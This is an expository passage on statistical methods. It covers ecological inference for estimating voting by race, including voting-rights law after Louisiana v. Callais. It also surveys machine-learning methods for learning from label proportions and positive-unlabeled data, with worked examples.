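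Kuriwaki and McCartan explain why the two methods so often fail together. King's model uses the same distribution for precincts with few and with many Black residents, so it makes the same assumption about averages as Goodman's regression. When that assumption holds, King's model can make better use of a limited number of precincts, but it does not remove the bias when the assumption fails.

### Covariates and tests with known answers

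The remedy in Cho's example was to compare similar precincts. McCartan and Kuriwaki formalize this with an assumption called *coarsening at random*. Under this assumption, among precincts with the same covariates z, such as income, age and population density, a group's expected rate is unrelated to its share of the precinct and to the precinct's size. They point out that without covariates, the assumption would mean that white voters have the same preferences in Seattle as in a heavily Republican town in rural Georgia.

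Under this assumption, the expected α at any fixed z is still a straight line in s, although its slope and height can change with z in any way. Their estimator uses this as follows:

1. Regress the precinct outcomes on the group shares, each multiplied by flexible functions of the covariates.
2. For every precinct, predict the outcome if all residents belonged to the group in question, keeping z as it is.
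3. Average these predictions, weighting each precinct by the number of group members who live there.
4. Correct the average with a weighted sum of the regression's errors. The weights come from a separate calculation, and the estimate remains consistent if either the regression or the weights are right.

Adding covariates can make the regression unstable. The share of a county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would probably account for much of the variation in white support for Wallace, but it also predicts the Black share of the county so well that little variation in s remains after controlling for it.

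Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on North Carolina's voter file, which lists the race, party and precinct of 5.1 million registrants. They reduced it to totals for 2,465 precincts and tried to recover party registration by race. In the full file, 19.5% of white and 73.8% of Black registrants were Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's model estimated a gap of 72 points. Their own estimator, with covariates for education, age, income, density and distance to a city or university, reduced the error by only 6 points. All the methods overestimated the Democratic share of Black registrants by 10 to 20 points, because Black voters in heavily Black precincts, which have the most influence on the fitted line, lean more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere.

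Another popular method, which models vote counts, was also fragile. Its estimate of Black Democratic registration was off by more than 40 percentage points when the researchers treated Libertarians, 0.6% of registrants, as a separate category.

The error can also be an underestimate. In 2020 ballot records from part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden voters voted for the Republican House candidate. The regression line gave 9%, and it implied that 102% of Trump voters voted for that candidate. Across 63 districts, the methods tended to underestimate such ticket splitting because people split their tickets least where their own party dominates.

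Outside such tests the true values are unknown, so the assumption needs checking. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that a more general regression, with suitable corrections, can test whether a group's rate varies with its share. McCartan and Kuriwaki also offer a test, but they describe it as approximate and weak, and they prefer a *sensitivity analysis*. This calculates how far an unobserved covariate could move the estimate, given how strongly that covariate relates to the outcome and to the group shares. In North Carolina, leaving out any one of the observed covariates would add a bias of less than 10 points. They conclude that a racial gap in registration certainly exists, even though their estimate of its size is about 10 points too large.

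### Voting-rights cases after *Louisiana v. Callais*

Ecological inference has had its greatest practical influence in lawsuits under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters when states redraw electoral districts. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* explains that the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Thornburg v. Gingles* required plaintiffs to show that the minority could form a majority in a fairly drawn district and that racially polarized voting kept it from electing its preferred candidates. Ballots are secret, so experts estimated polarization from precinct totals. Courts in the late 1980s considered only whether polarization existed, whatever its cause, and some scholars concluded that the estimates should not control for covariates at all.

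On April 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Louisiana v. Callais* that a map with a second majority-Black district was unconstitutional. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act remains in force, but NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) said the decision "all but guts" the act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, proving a violation now requires evidence supporting "a strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that plaintiffs must also control for party affiliation and show that partisanship alone does not explain the polarized voting.

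Even a perfect estimate of the vote by race is no longer enough for a plaintiff to meet this standard. Suppose that 90% of Black voters and 20% of white voters are Democrats, and that 95% of Democrats and 5% of everyone else vote for a certain candidate, whatever their race. The candidate then gets 86% of the Black vote and 23% of the white vote, but party explains the entire 63-point gap.

Controlling for party in this sense differs from adding covariates to the regression, which helps estimate the same overall rate for each group more accurately. The Court asks about the racial difference among voters of one party, which is harder to estimate from totals. In North Carolina, only 2.8% of Black registrants are Republicans. Even where the voter file gives their number in each precinct, their votes are a tiny part of any total, so estimating them requires extreme extrapolation.

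### How the problem differs from learning from label proportions

In LLP, the learner sees the features of every member of a bag but only the proportions of the labels. In ecological inference, the features usually come as group shares too. With a single yes-or-no feature this makes no difference, because a list of 600 Black and 400 white residents without their votes contains the same information as knowing that 60% of 1,000 residents are Black.

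The difference appears when there is more than one feature. If 60% of a precinct's residents are Black and 50% are under 40, Black residents under 40 may make up anywhere from 10% to 50% of the precinct. An LLP learner can count them and fit a posterior η(x) in which x contains both race and age. An analyst who has only the two percentages does not know how many residents there are in each combined race and age group, or how many of them voted.

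LLP also differs in its goal, which is to learn a classifier for single new instances, while ecological inference estimates the averages b and w, often for a particular place and a past election. Even an exact value of b gives every Black resident of the precinct the same probability of having voted.

The two fields share their central assumption. Ma and colleagues require that a label in a structured bag depend only on its own instance's features. When race is the only feature, this condition implies Goodman's constancy. Random bags would satisfy constancy on average, but precincts are not random groups of residents. Detailed individual records make the assumption easier to defend, because differences in age or income can account for some of the differences between precincts. Voter files contain such records in some states, so an election there comes close to an LLP problem, with features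 for each registrant and votes only by precinct. Kuriwaki and McCartan list this combination of individual features and precinct votes among the directions for future research.

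## Estimators for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an instance by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the instance positive if the sum is above zero. Standard software finds good weights when the labels are visible, but with only label proportions, training needs a substitute for the labels. *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* (Tsai and Lin, 2019) divides earlier methods into those that estimate the label of every instance and those that estimate the mean of each class. The class means are enough for logistic regression and several similar methods because of the form of their loss.

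### The average that replaces the labels

Write f(x) = w·x for the score, where w holds the weights and one feature always equals 1, so that its weight acts as an intercept. Logistic regression predicts the probability h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))) and trains with the cross-entropy loss. Substituting h into that loss gives, for either label,

log(1 + exp(f(x))) − y·f(x).

Only the second term contains the label. Averaging over all N = mk training instances gives the average of log(1 + exp(w·x)), which needs no labels, minus w·μ, where

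μ = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N)/N.

This vector is the *mean operator*. It has one entry per feature, and the entry for the constant feature is the share of positives. Many papers code the labels as −1 and 1, which turns μ into 2μ minus the average of all the feature vectors. That average requires no labels, so either version can be computed from the other.

If four instances have x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first and last are positive, the average of yx is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 and the share of positives is 1/2. If the middle two are positive instead, neither number changes. The two labelings disagree about every instance, but every weight w has the same logistic loss under both, so logistic regression returns the same classifier.

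In 2014, Patrini, Nock and colleagues proved this in *(Almost) No Label No Cry* for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss, the square loss and the Matsushita loss √(1 + v²) − v. For these losses, two labelings of the same instances give every linear classifier the same loss exactly when their mean operators are equal. This makes the mean operator μ a *minimal sufficient statistic* for the labels, meaning that it holds all the information about them that affects the loss and nothing more.

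Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, give a short proof that covers more losses. Let v be the margin, which is f(x) for a positive instance and −f(x) for a negative one, and write the loss as

l(v) = ½[l(v) + l(−v)] + ½[l(v) − l(−v)].

The first bracket is the same for both labels. If the second is proportional to v, the labels affect the average loss only through the average of v, and therefore only through μ. For the logistic loss, the second bracket is −v. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − v), which support vector machines use, the second bracket is not proportional to v. It is −2 at v = 1 and −4 at v = 3, where proportionality would require −6.

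Most existing training programs can use this result with little change. The program receives every instance twice, once with each label, and adds a constant multiple of μ to each update. The method also works with kernels, which transform the features in a fixed way so that a linear method can draw curved boundaries. A neural network changes its features during training, so a single average computed in advance is not enough.

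### The mean map

Quadrianto and colleagues estimate μ by assuming *class-conditional invariance*: positives have the same distribution of features in every bag, and so do negatives. Bags then differ only in their mix. If c₁ is the mean of the positives and c₀ the mean of the negatives, the average feature vector of bag j is approximately

x̄ⱼ = αⱼc₁ + (1 − αⱼ)c₀.

Suppose that a blood marker averages 6 in patients with a disease and 2 in patients without it, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Clinic 1 has 400 patients, 80% of them sick, and clinic 2 has 400 patients, 30% of them sick. The analyst sees everybody's marker value and the two percentages, but no diagnoses. The clinic averages are 5.2 and 3.2 (apart from sampling noise), so a difference of 50 points in the share of sick patients goes with a difference of 2 in the marker. Going from 0% to 100% would therefore change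 it by 4. The general solution for two bags is

c₁ = ((1 − α₂)x̄₁ − (1 − α₁)x̄₂)/(α₁ − α₂),

which here is (0.7 × 5.2 − 0.2 × 3.2)/0.5 = 6, and the corresponding formula for c₀ gives 2. The method, called the *mean map*, has four steps:

1. Average the features in each bag.
2. For each feature, fit a line to the bag averages as a function of α, and read it at α = 1 and α = 0 to get c₁ and c₀.
3. Multiply c₁ by the base rate p to get μ.
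4. Minimize the logistic loss with this μ, plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights.

For the clinics, p = 0.55 and μ = 3.3. If the marker is normally distributed in each group, the fitted classifier has its cutoff at 3.8 and is right for 84% of patients (ignoring sampling noise and the penalty), which is the best any classifier can do using only the marker. The penalty is necessary because the loss otherwise has no minimum when a noisy estimate of μ lies outside the range that any labeling could produce. With more than two classes, the method needs at least as many bags as classes. If the base rate among new patients is unknown, Quadrianto and colleagues estimate it by finding the mixture of class means closest to the new patients' average.

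Step 2 is Goodman's regression with features and labels exchanged. Goodman assumed that a group votes the same way in every precinct, while the mean map requires sick patients to have the same symptoms in every clinic. These assumptions usually contradict each other. Suppose that 80% of sick and 20% of healthy patients cough in every clinic. Where half the patients are sick, 80% of those who cough are sick, but where 10% are sick, only 31% of those who cough are. The posterior therefore varies between bags under the mean map's assumption, whereas Ma and colleagues assume that it is constant. Both assumptions can hold only if the features determine the label or all bags have the same proportion. The mean map's assumption is more natural when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, while a constant posterior suits features that influence the label, as income influences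 a vote.

Quadrianto and colleagues also explain why a simpler method fails. This method, known in ecological inference as the neighborhood model, gives each instance the proportion of positives in its bag as a probability and averages these probabilities over similar instances. If the classes are perfectly distinguishable and two equally large bags are 40% and 50% positive, it assigns 45.6% to every positive instance and 44.5% to every negative one. The mean map separates the two classes in the same data.

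### Bags with similar proportions

Dividing by α₁ − α₂ amplifies any error in the bag averages. In a clinic of 400 with a fixed number of sick patients, the standard error of the average is 2/√400 = 0.1. The true difference between sick and healthy patients is 4, and the table shows how the amplified error affects the estimate of it.

| Shares of sick patients in the two clinics | True difference between the clinic averages | Standard error of the estimated class difference | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign |
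|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 2 | 0.28 | Practically 0 |
| 55% and 50% | 0.2 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 51% and 50% | 0.04 | 14 | 39% |

An estimate with the wrong sign makes the classifier rank patients backwards, from most to least healthy. Errors in the proportions also distort the estimate. If clinic 1 reports 56% instead of 55%, the estimated class difference in the second row falls from 4 to 0.2/0.06 = 3.3, even if the averages are exact.

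Random bags satisfy invariance automatically, but their proportions get closer together as the bag size k grows. The errors in their averages shrink at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. With m random bags, the standard error of the class difference is about 2/√(m·p(1 − p)) for this marker, which falls as bags are added but does not depend on their size. For 100 bags and p = 1/2, it is 0.4 whether each bag has 10 patients or 10,000.

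Quadrianto and colleagues prove a general version of these results. Their bound on the error in μ falls with the square root of the bag sizes, but it contains the inverse of the matrix of proportions, which grows as the bags' proportions become more alike. An error in μ changes the fitted weights by at most that error divided by λ. In their experiments on a DNA dataset with three classes, the mean map misclassified 14.8% of instances when two of the three bags were pure, and 31.3% when every bag contained all three classes. Always predicting the most common class would have misclassified 41.6%. When there were more bags than classes, giving more weight to larger and more informative bags reduced the error on seven of eight datasets, in one case from 33.4% to 21.1%.

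### When classes differ between bags

The mean map can mislabel every instance, even with only two bags. Suppose that in bag A, 60% of the instances are positive with x = 1, and 40% are negative with x = −9. In bag B, 40% are positive with x = 9, and 60% are negative with x = −1. A cutoff at zero separates the classes perfectly. The average of x is −3 in bag A and 3 in bag B, so the bag with more positives has the lower average. The mean map therefore infers class means of −15 for positives and 15 for negatives, so its classifier gets every label wrong. *∝SVM for Learning with Label Proportions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) constructs a similar two-bag dataset on which the mean map has 0% accuracy.

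Patrini and colleagues relaxed invariance in the *Laplacian mean map*. They give each bag its own class means, c₁ⱼ and c₀ⱼ, which leaves m equations for 2m unknown vectors, the same shortage as in ecological inference. To choose among the solutions, the method minimizes

Σⱼ gⱼ‖x̄ⱼ − αⱼc₁ⱼ − (1 − αⱼ)c₀ⱼ‖² + γ Σᵢ<ⱼ vᵢⱼ(‖c₁ᵢ − c₁ⱼ‖² + ‖c₀ᵢ − c₀ⱼ‖²),

plus a very small term that makes the solution unique. The weights gⱼ are the analyst's choice. The similarity vᵢⱼ is near 1 when bags i and j have nearly the same average and near 0 when their averages are far apart, for example exp(−‖x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ‖²/s) for some scale s. The first sum makes the class means fit the bag averages, and the second pulls the class means of similar bags together. The solution comes from one system of linear equations, whose size depends on the number of bags rather than the number of instances.

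The assumption is now that bags with similar averages have similar positives and similar negatives. This is weaker than invariance because distant bags may differ. With equal similarities and a very strong penalty, all bags share one pair of class means, as in the mean map. The weaker assumption can still be wrong, since two districts with the same average income may have very different rich voters. It also doesn't fix the two-bag example, where the estimated slope has the wrong sign for every value of the similarity.

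Patrini and colleagues give two error bounds. The first limits the error of the estimates for the bags, and it shrinks as the bags' averages move apart. This is hard to reconcile with the equations, because a half-positive bag whose classes average t + c and t − c has the average t for every c, so its distance from other bags does not depend on c. Under the second bound, the squared distance between the classifier weights fitted with the estimated μ and with the true μ is at most the squared error in μ divided by 2λ + q, where q is a positive number that grows with the typical size of the features. Earlier bounds were looser because they lacked q.

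### Alternating between labels and weights

The *alternating mean map*, from the same paper, starts with the weights from the Laplacian mean map. In each round, it labels αk instances of every bag positive, computes μ from these guessed labels, and refits the weights. The "min" version picks the highest-scoring instances, which minimizes the loss of the current weights, given the proportions. The "max" version picks the lowest-scoring ones, which maximizes it. Both versions only need to sort the scores within each bag. The method returns the weights with the lowest loss from any round.

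The two-bag example shows how the max version, though it seems perverse, can succeed where the min version fails. The starting classifier is backward, giving the highest scores to the lowest values of x. The min version therefore labels all the −9s in bag A positive, along with a third of the 1s. Refitting to these labels gives another backward classifier, and every later round repeats the same labels. The max version labels the highest values of x positive, which matches the true labels, so one refit produces a perfect classifier. Patrini and colleagues likewise found that a single round of the max version ranked all instances correctly on the dataset of Yu and colleagues.

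The tests used bags that depended on the features. For ten small datasets, the bags were clusters of similar instances, and each pair of methods was compared 50 times. The best Laplacian version beat the mean map in 38 comparisons and lost in 3. For four larger datasets, each bag held the instances with the same value of one feature, which was then deleted. One of these datasets had 299,285 census records, grouped by race into five bags. With only the five bag proportions as label information, the mean map had an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, the Laplacian mean map 0.85, and the min version 0.90. Logistic regression trained on about 200,000 individual labels reached 0.94.

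On 8,124 mushrooms grouped into ten bags by cap color, the Laplacian mean map scored 0.89, but the min version that started from it ended at 0.03, which means its classifier separated the two classes almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. The max version started from the plain mean map, which had scored 0.05, and ended at 0.997. No version was consistently best on the larger datasets.

### Inverse calibration

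The hinge loss does not fit the mean-operator approach, so researchers who preferred support vector machines (SVMs) looked for other ways to handle the labels. *SVM Classifier Estimation from Group Probabilities* (Rueping, 2010) treats each bag's average as one training example. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−f)) is often used to *calibrate* a classifier, or turn its scores f into probabilities. Rueping inverts this formula to give a bag with proportion α the target score log(α/(1 − α)). Training then keeps the weights small while bringing each bag's average score close to its target.

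The method does not penalize deviations from the target of up to ε/(α(1 − α)), where ε is the tolerated error in the proportion α. The tolerance is wider when α is near 0 or 1 because a small change in α then changes the target a lot. Pure bags would have infinite targets, so the method first moves their α slightly away from 0 or 1.

For the two clinics, the targets are 1.39 and −0.85. The line through them crosses zero at a marker value of 3.96, close to the best cutoff of 3.8. But converting an average score into a probability does not generally give the average of the probabilities. If one member of a bag of ten has a score of 9 and the others have −1, the average score is 0. The method converts this to a predicted proportion of 50%, although the classifier labels only one member positive. Inverse calibration also fails on the two-bag example, because the bag with the lower average has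 the higher target.

Rueping tested the method on 12 small datasets with random bags of 2 to 64 instances and six kernels, 432 trials in all. It was more accurate than the mean map in about two thirds of them. The advantage grew with bag size k, from 40 of 72 trials at k = 2 to 58 of 72 at k = 32.

### Proportion-SVM

Yu and colleagues objected that a bag's average can be a poor summary of its members. Their proportion-SVM (written ∝SVM) includes a guessed label zᵢ, equal to 1 or −1, for every instance and minimizes

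½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢf(xᵢ)) + C_p Σⱼ |α̂ⱼ − αⱼ|

over the weights and the labels together. The first term favors a wide margin between the classes, and the second is the hinge loss for the guessed labels. In the third, α̂ⱼ is the share of bag j that has a positive guessed label. C and C_p set the importance of the second and third terms. Minimizing this exactly is NP-hard, so Yu and colleagues propose two approximate solvers. The alternating solver works as follows:

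1. Guess all labels at random, and replace C with a value 100,000 times smaller.
2. Keep the labels fixed and train an ordinary SVM.
3. Keep the classifier fixed and find the best labels for each bag separately.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective hardly changes, then raise C by half and continue, until it reaches its full value.
5. Run the whole procedure from ten random starts and keep the result with the lowest objective.

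Sorting solves Step 3 without a search through all 2ᵏ labelings of a bag of k instances. Starting with all labels negative, the solver computes, for each instance, how much the hinge loss would fall if its label became positive. For any given number of positives, the best choice is the instances with the largest reductions, so the solver compares only k + 1 labelings.

Suppose a bag has scores 1.5, 0.2, −0.4 and −2, and α = 3/4. With zero, one, two, three and four positives, the total hinge loss is 4.3, 1.8, 1.4, 2.2 and 5.2. Two positives give the lowest loss, but α̂ is 1/4 too low. If C_p is ten times C, the proportion penalty adds 2.5, for a total of 3.9, so the solver chooses three positives, with a total of 2.2. The instance with a score of −0.4 gets a positive label because of its bag's proportion, and the next SVM is trained on that label.

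Each step lowers the objective or leaves it unchanged, so the solver converges, but it can stop at a *local minimum*, where neither step alone can improve the result. In the two-bag example, labels that start backwards can stay backwards, as in the min version. The true labels have a much lower objective because an SVM can fit them with no hinge loss, so they will be selected if any restart finds them. Raising C gradually also helps, but neither restarts nor this method guarantees the best solution.

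The second solver, a *convex relaxation*, does not need random starts. In an equivalent form of the SVM problem, the proportions become constraints, and the labels otherwise appear only in the products zᵢzⱼ. The solver treats the matrix of these products as the unknown and allows weighted averages of the matrices that come from real labelings. This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. There are too many labelings to include them all, so the solver adds one at a time, choosing each by an approximate search, and typically stops within ten rounds. The result may be a blend of several labelings, from which the solver extracts one score per instance. Reversing all labels leaves every product unchanged, so the solver uses the training bags to decide which class is positive.

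Yu and colleagues tested both solvers on random bags. The table gives the accuracy in percent on one of their DNA classification tasks, with a kernel that allows curved decision boundaries.

| Bag size | Mean map | Inverse calibration | ∝SVM, alternating | ∝SVM, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| 16 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| 64 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 92.5 | 85.3 |

Most datasets had smaller differences. On heart disease data with a linear classifier and bags of 64, the four accuracies were 76.1%, 73.0%, 76.6% and 79.4%.

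Proportion-SVM can work even when all bags have the same proportion, a case in which the mean map has no solution. On congressional voting records in bags of eight, all with α = 38.6%, the alternating solver was 94.2% accurate. The method uses the features to find a wide gap between two clusters, and the proportion to decide which cluster is positive. If every α were 1/2, reversing all labels and weights would leave the objective unchanged, so the choice of positive cluster would be arbitrary. If the classes do not form separate clusters, the gap may be unrelated to the labels.

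### Conflicting test results

In each of these papers, the authors' own method performed best, and the results conflict. Inverse calibration beat the mean map in most of Rueping's trials but in only 4 of 50 comparisons by Patrini and colleagues. Alternating ∝SVM usually won in the tests of Yu and colleagues but lost all 50 comparisons with the Laplacian mean map. Patrini and colleagues found that reversing the sign of the classifiers it learned often improved them. They also estimated that one run of it on 48,842 census records would take more than 100 hours.

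The most likely reason is how the researchers formed the bags. Rueping used random bags, as did Yu and colleagues, while Patrini and colleagues clustered similar instances. Clustered bags can have very different proportions, which helps the mean-map methods, but the similarity within each bag gives the label-guessing methods few clues about which instances are positive. The measures also differed, with the first two papers reporting accuracy and the third reporting ranking quality. The win counts are of little use for choosing a method today because the datasets were mostly small tables, whereas current research, including that of Ma and colleagues, trains neural networks.

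Guessing labels makes classes look more distinct than they are, regardless of the dataset. In the earlier population, with equal numbers of type A instances (η = 0.8) and type B instances (η = 0.2) in random bags, a method that labels the highest-scoring αk instances of each bag positive gives a positive label to about 89% of type A instances at k = 10 and 99% at k = 1,000. The classifier still puts both types on the correct side of the decision boundary, but its probabilities are too extreme, especially with larger bags. The mean map avoids this bias here because it never labels individual instances.

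## Two groups with different class proportions

The mean map recovers the average features of positives and negatives, which is enough for logistic regression and a few related methods. The same equations hold for the entire distribution of the features, so two unlabeled sets with different, known shares of positives are enough to train any classifier, including a neural network, with any loss.

### Separating two mixtures

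Suppose that a share a of set 1 is positive and a smaller share b of set 2. Let p₊ be the distribution of features among positives and p₋ the distribution among negatives. Under class-conditional invariance, both sets mix the same p₊ and p₋, so the distributions that an analyst can observe are

q₁ = a·p₊ + (1 − a)·p₋ and q₂ = b·p₊ + (1 − b)·p₋.

Solving for the two unknown distributions gives

p₊ = [(1 − b)q₁ − (1 − a)q₂]/(a − b) and p₋ = [a·q₂ − b·q₁]/(a − b).

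In the previous section's example, 80% of patients are sick in clinic 1 and 30% in clinic 2. Suppose that 68% of patients cough in clinic 1 and 38% in clinic 2. Then the cough rate is (0.7 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.38)/0.5 = 80% among sick patients and (0.8 × 0.38 − 0.3 × 0.68)/0.5 = 20% among healthy ones. We can calculate both rates without knowing which patients are sick.

Clinic 1's data alone would not determine u and v, the shares of sick and healthy patients who cough. They give only the equation 0.68 = 0.8u + 0.2v, which allows any u from 60% to 85%, just as one precinct's totals give only a range for each group's turnout.

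Classifying new patients requires a third number, the base rate p where the classifier will be used, because the chance that a coughing patient is sick depends on p.

### Training without labels

Estimating whole distributions is difficult when there are many features, but training does not require it. Write ℓ⁺ for a model's loss on an instance if its label is positive and ℓ⁻ for the loss if it is negative. With E₊ and E₋ for averages over the two classes, the risk is

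L(h) = p·E₊[ℓ⁺] + (1 − p)·E₋[ℓ⁻].

Substituting the formulas for p₊ and p₋ replaces these with averages E₁ and E₂ over the two unlabeled sets:

L(h) = p·((1 − b)E₁[ℓ⁺] − (1 − a)E₂[ℓ⁺])/(a − b) + (1 − p)·(a·E₂[ℓ⁻] − b·E₁[ℓ⁻])/(a − b).

The loss now includes every instance under both labels, once with a positive weight and once with a negative one. For the two clinics and p = 0.55, the loss for labeling a clinic 1 patient sick has weight 0.77, and the loss for labeling the same patient healthy has weight −0.27. For a clinic 2 patient, the weights are −0.22 for sick and 0.72 for healthy.

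Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, derived this formula and proved that no similar formula exists for one set. Suppose the risk always equaled the average of c·ℓ⁺ + d·ℓ⁻ over set 1, for some constants c and d, and let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A classifier that calls everyone positive has risk 1 − p, so d = 1 − p. One that calls everyone negative has risk p, so c = p. If the classes are perfectly separable, some classifier makes no mistakes and has zero risk, but the formula gives it a risk of a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p, which is 47% in clinic 1 with p = 0.55. The theorem excludes only formulas of this kind, so a clustering method can still learn from one set if the classes happen to form clusters.

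Lu and colleagues trained neural networks on pairs of unlabeled sets made from standard image collections. The table shows the percentage of test images each network misclassified.

| Task | 10% of the labels | Two unlabeled sets, 90% and 10% positive | Two unlabeled sets, 80% and 20% positive | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd handwritten digits | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Two groups of house-number digits | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
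| Animals or vehicles | 12.5 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 9.3 |

The task gets harder as the shares approach each other, because the error bound contains 1/(a − b).

The researchers also gave the method wrong values of a and b, up to 20% too high or too low. With digit sets that were 70% and 30% positive, the error stayed between 4.19% and 4.25%, and they concluded that the method is safe to use with inaccurate shares. This result is less general than it looks. They trained with a loss for which ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻ = 1, and the digits were 49% positive. For such a loss and p = 1/2, a and b have no effect on which classifier is best. To see why, take a classifier and call its average error rate on the two classes B. If it has to guess which set an instance came from, with equal weight on both sets, its error rate is

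D = (a − b)·B + (1 − a + b)/2.

The classifier with the lowest D also has the lowest B, whatever the shares are. With a base rate of 10%, however, the best cutoff depends on a and b, so errors in those values would matter more.

### Positive and unlabeled data

A hospital may have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and a much larger collection of records in which nobody has looked for it. *Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* trains a classifier from such data. It is the special case in which set 1 contains only positives, so a = 1, and set 2 is an unlabeled sample with an unknown selection of positives, so b = π. If the unlabeled sample represents the population, then p = π too, and the formula simplifies to

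L(h) = π·E₊[ℓ⁺] + E_U[ℓ⁻] − π·E₊[ℓ⁻],

where E_U is the average over the unlabeled set. The middle term treats every unlabeled instance as a negative. A share π of them are actually positive, and the last term subtracts the loss that they add.

Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama proposed this approach in 2014 for losses with ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻ = 1, which make training non-convex. Their 2015 version works for any loss. Training a linear model is then convex if ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ is the negative of the model's score, as with the logistic loss. The same condition makes the mean operator sufficient.

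Unlabeled data can be more useful than labeled negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a proof that the error bound for PU learning is tighter than the one for ordinary training when

π/√n₊ + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n₋,

where n₊, n_U and n₋ are the numbers of labeled positives, unlabeled instances and labeled negatives. With π = 10%, 100 positives and unlimited unlabeled data, the bound is tighter than the one for the same positives with up to 8,100 negatives. This comparison concerns upper bounds on the error, not the errors themselves, and it requires a model that is not too flexible.

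### When the estimated risk goes below zero

A flexible network can make the PU risk estimate negative by memorizing the confirmed cases, because the formula subtracts a term. Suppose that π = 0.5 and that the network gives every confirmed case a probability of 0.999 and every unlabeled record 0.001. With the cross-entropy loss, E₊[ℓ⁺] and E_U[ℓ⁻] are both about 0.001, but E₊[ℓ⁻] is 6.9, so the estimated risk is about −3.45. The true risk can't be negative, and this network classifies every record outside the memorized list as healthy. With more extreme probabilities, the estimate falls without limit. A simple linear model can't do this as easily, because it has to give similar outputs to the confirmed cases and to the unlabeled records that resemble them.

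The two terms that cause the trouble, E_U[ℓ⁻] − π·E₊[ℓ⁻], together estimate (1 − π)·E₋[ℓ⁻], which cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace them with

max{0, E_U[ℓ⁻] − π·E₊[ℓ⁻]}.

Their algorithm trains on small batches of data. When the difference is negative in a batch, the algorithm reverses the update so that the difference rises. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially with the amount of data if the true loss on negatives stays above some positive constant.

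In their tests on four datasets, with 1,000 labeled positives each, networks trained on the original formula overfitted badly, and the correction fixed this. The corrected method also beat ordinary training with labeled negatives on three datasets and tied on the fourth, though the researchers chose the number of negatives to make this likely. On the animal and vehicle photographs, ordinary training used about 560 negatives, a quarter of the number at which the two methods' error bounds would be equal with unlimited unlabeled data.

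Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with two mixed sets in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*. The estimated losses of both classes contain a subtraction in this setting, so both need a correction. They argued that a floor at zero wastes data because a batch with a negative estimate contributes nothing, and they proposed functions that turn negative estimates into positive penalties. Across their datasets, models and losses, overfitting appeared when the estimated risk went below zero. The association is strong, but they only conjecture that it is causal. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative estimator to data with few positives, some of which are hard to distinguish from negatives.

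### Where π comes from

All these formulas treat π as known, but a hospital with a list of cases and a pile of records usually doesn't know it. The data limit π without determining it. Since q_U = π·p₊ + (1 − π)·p₋ and p₋ cannot be negative, π·p₊(x) cannot exceed q_U(x) for any x. Therefore

π ≤ inf q_U(x)/p₊(x),

where inf is the lowest value that the ratio takes or approaches.

Take a feature with three values, and let p₊ = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and q_U = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The ratios q_U/p₊ for the first two values are 0.4 and 0.6, and the third value sets no limit because no positive has it. So π is at most 0.4, and any smaller value fits the data equally well.

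| Assumed π | Implied distribution of negatives | Posterior for each value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0, 0.17, 0.83 | 1, 0.67, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.5, 0.33, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.28, 0.56 | 0.25, 0.17, 0 |

The posterior is π·p₊(x)/q_U(x), so changing π multiplies every posterior by the same factor. The data therefore determine which instances are more likely to be positive, but not whether any posterior is above 1/2. At π = 0.4, the classifier labels the first two values positive, and at π = 0.1, it labels every value negative.

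*Irreducibility*, a condition that Gilles Blanchard and two colleagues introduced in 2010, makes the upper bound exact. It requires that p₋ is not a mixture that contains some of p₊. In the example, this means that some value common among positives never occurs among negatives, which is true only in the first row of the table. The stricter *anchor set* assumption requires a set of feature values that occurs with positive probability and only among positives. If irreducibility fails, the bound is still valid but lies above the true π.

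Most estimators compute this bound for data with too many features to compare the distributions directly. One way is to train a detector that flags some instances as positive. If it flags 50% of the known positives and 20% of the unlabeled set, π is at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Detectors that find purer groups of positives give lower, more accurate bounds. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes the upward bias of such estimates and credits a method by du Plessis and colleagues with removing it. That method fits a multiple of p₊ to q_U and rejects multiples that would make any posterior greater than 1. But this restriction is the same bound, so it cannot remove the bias that remains when irreducibility fails.

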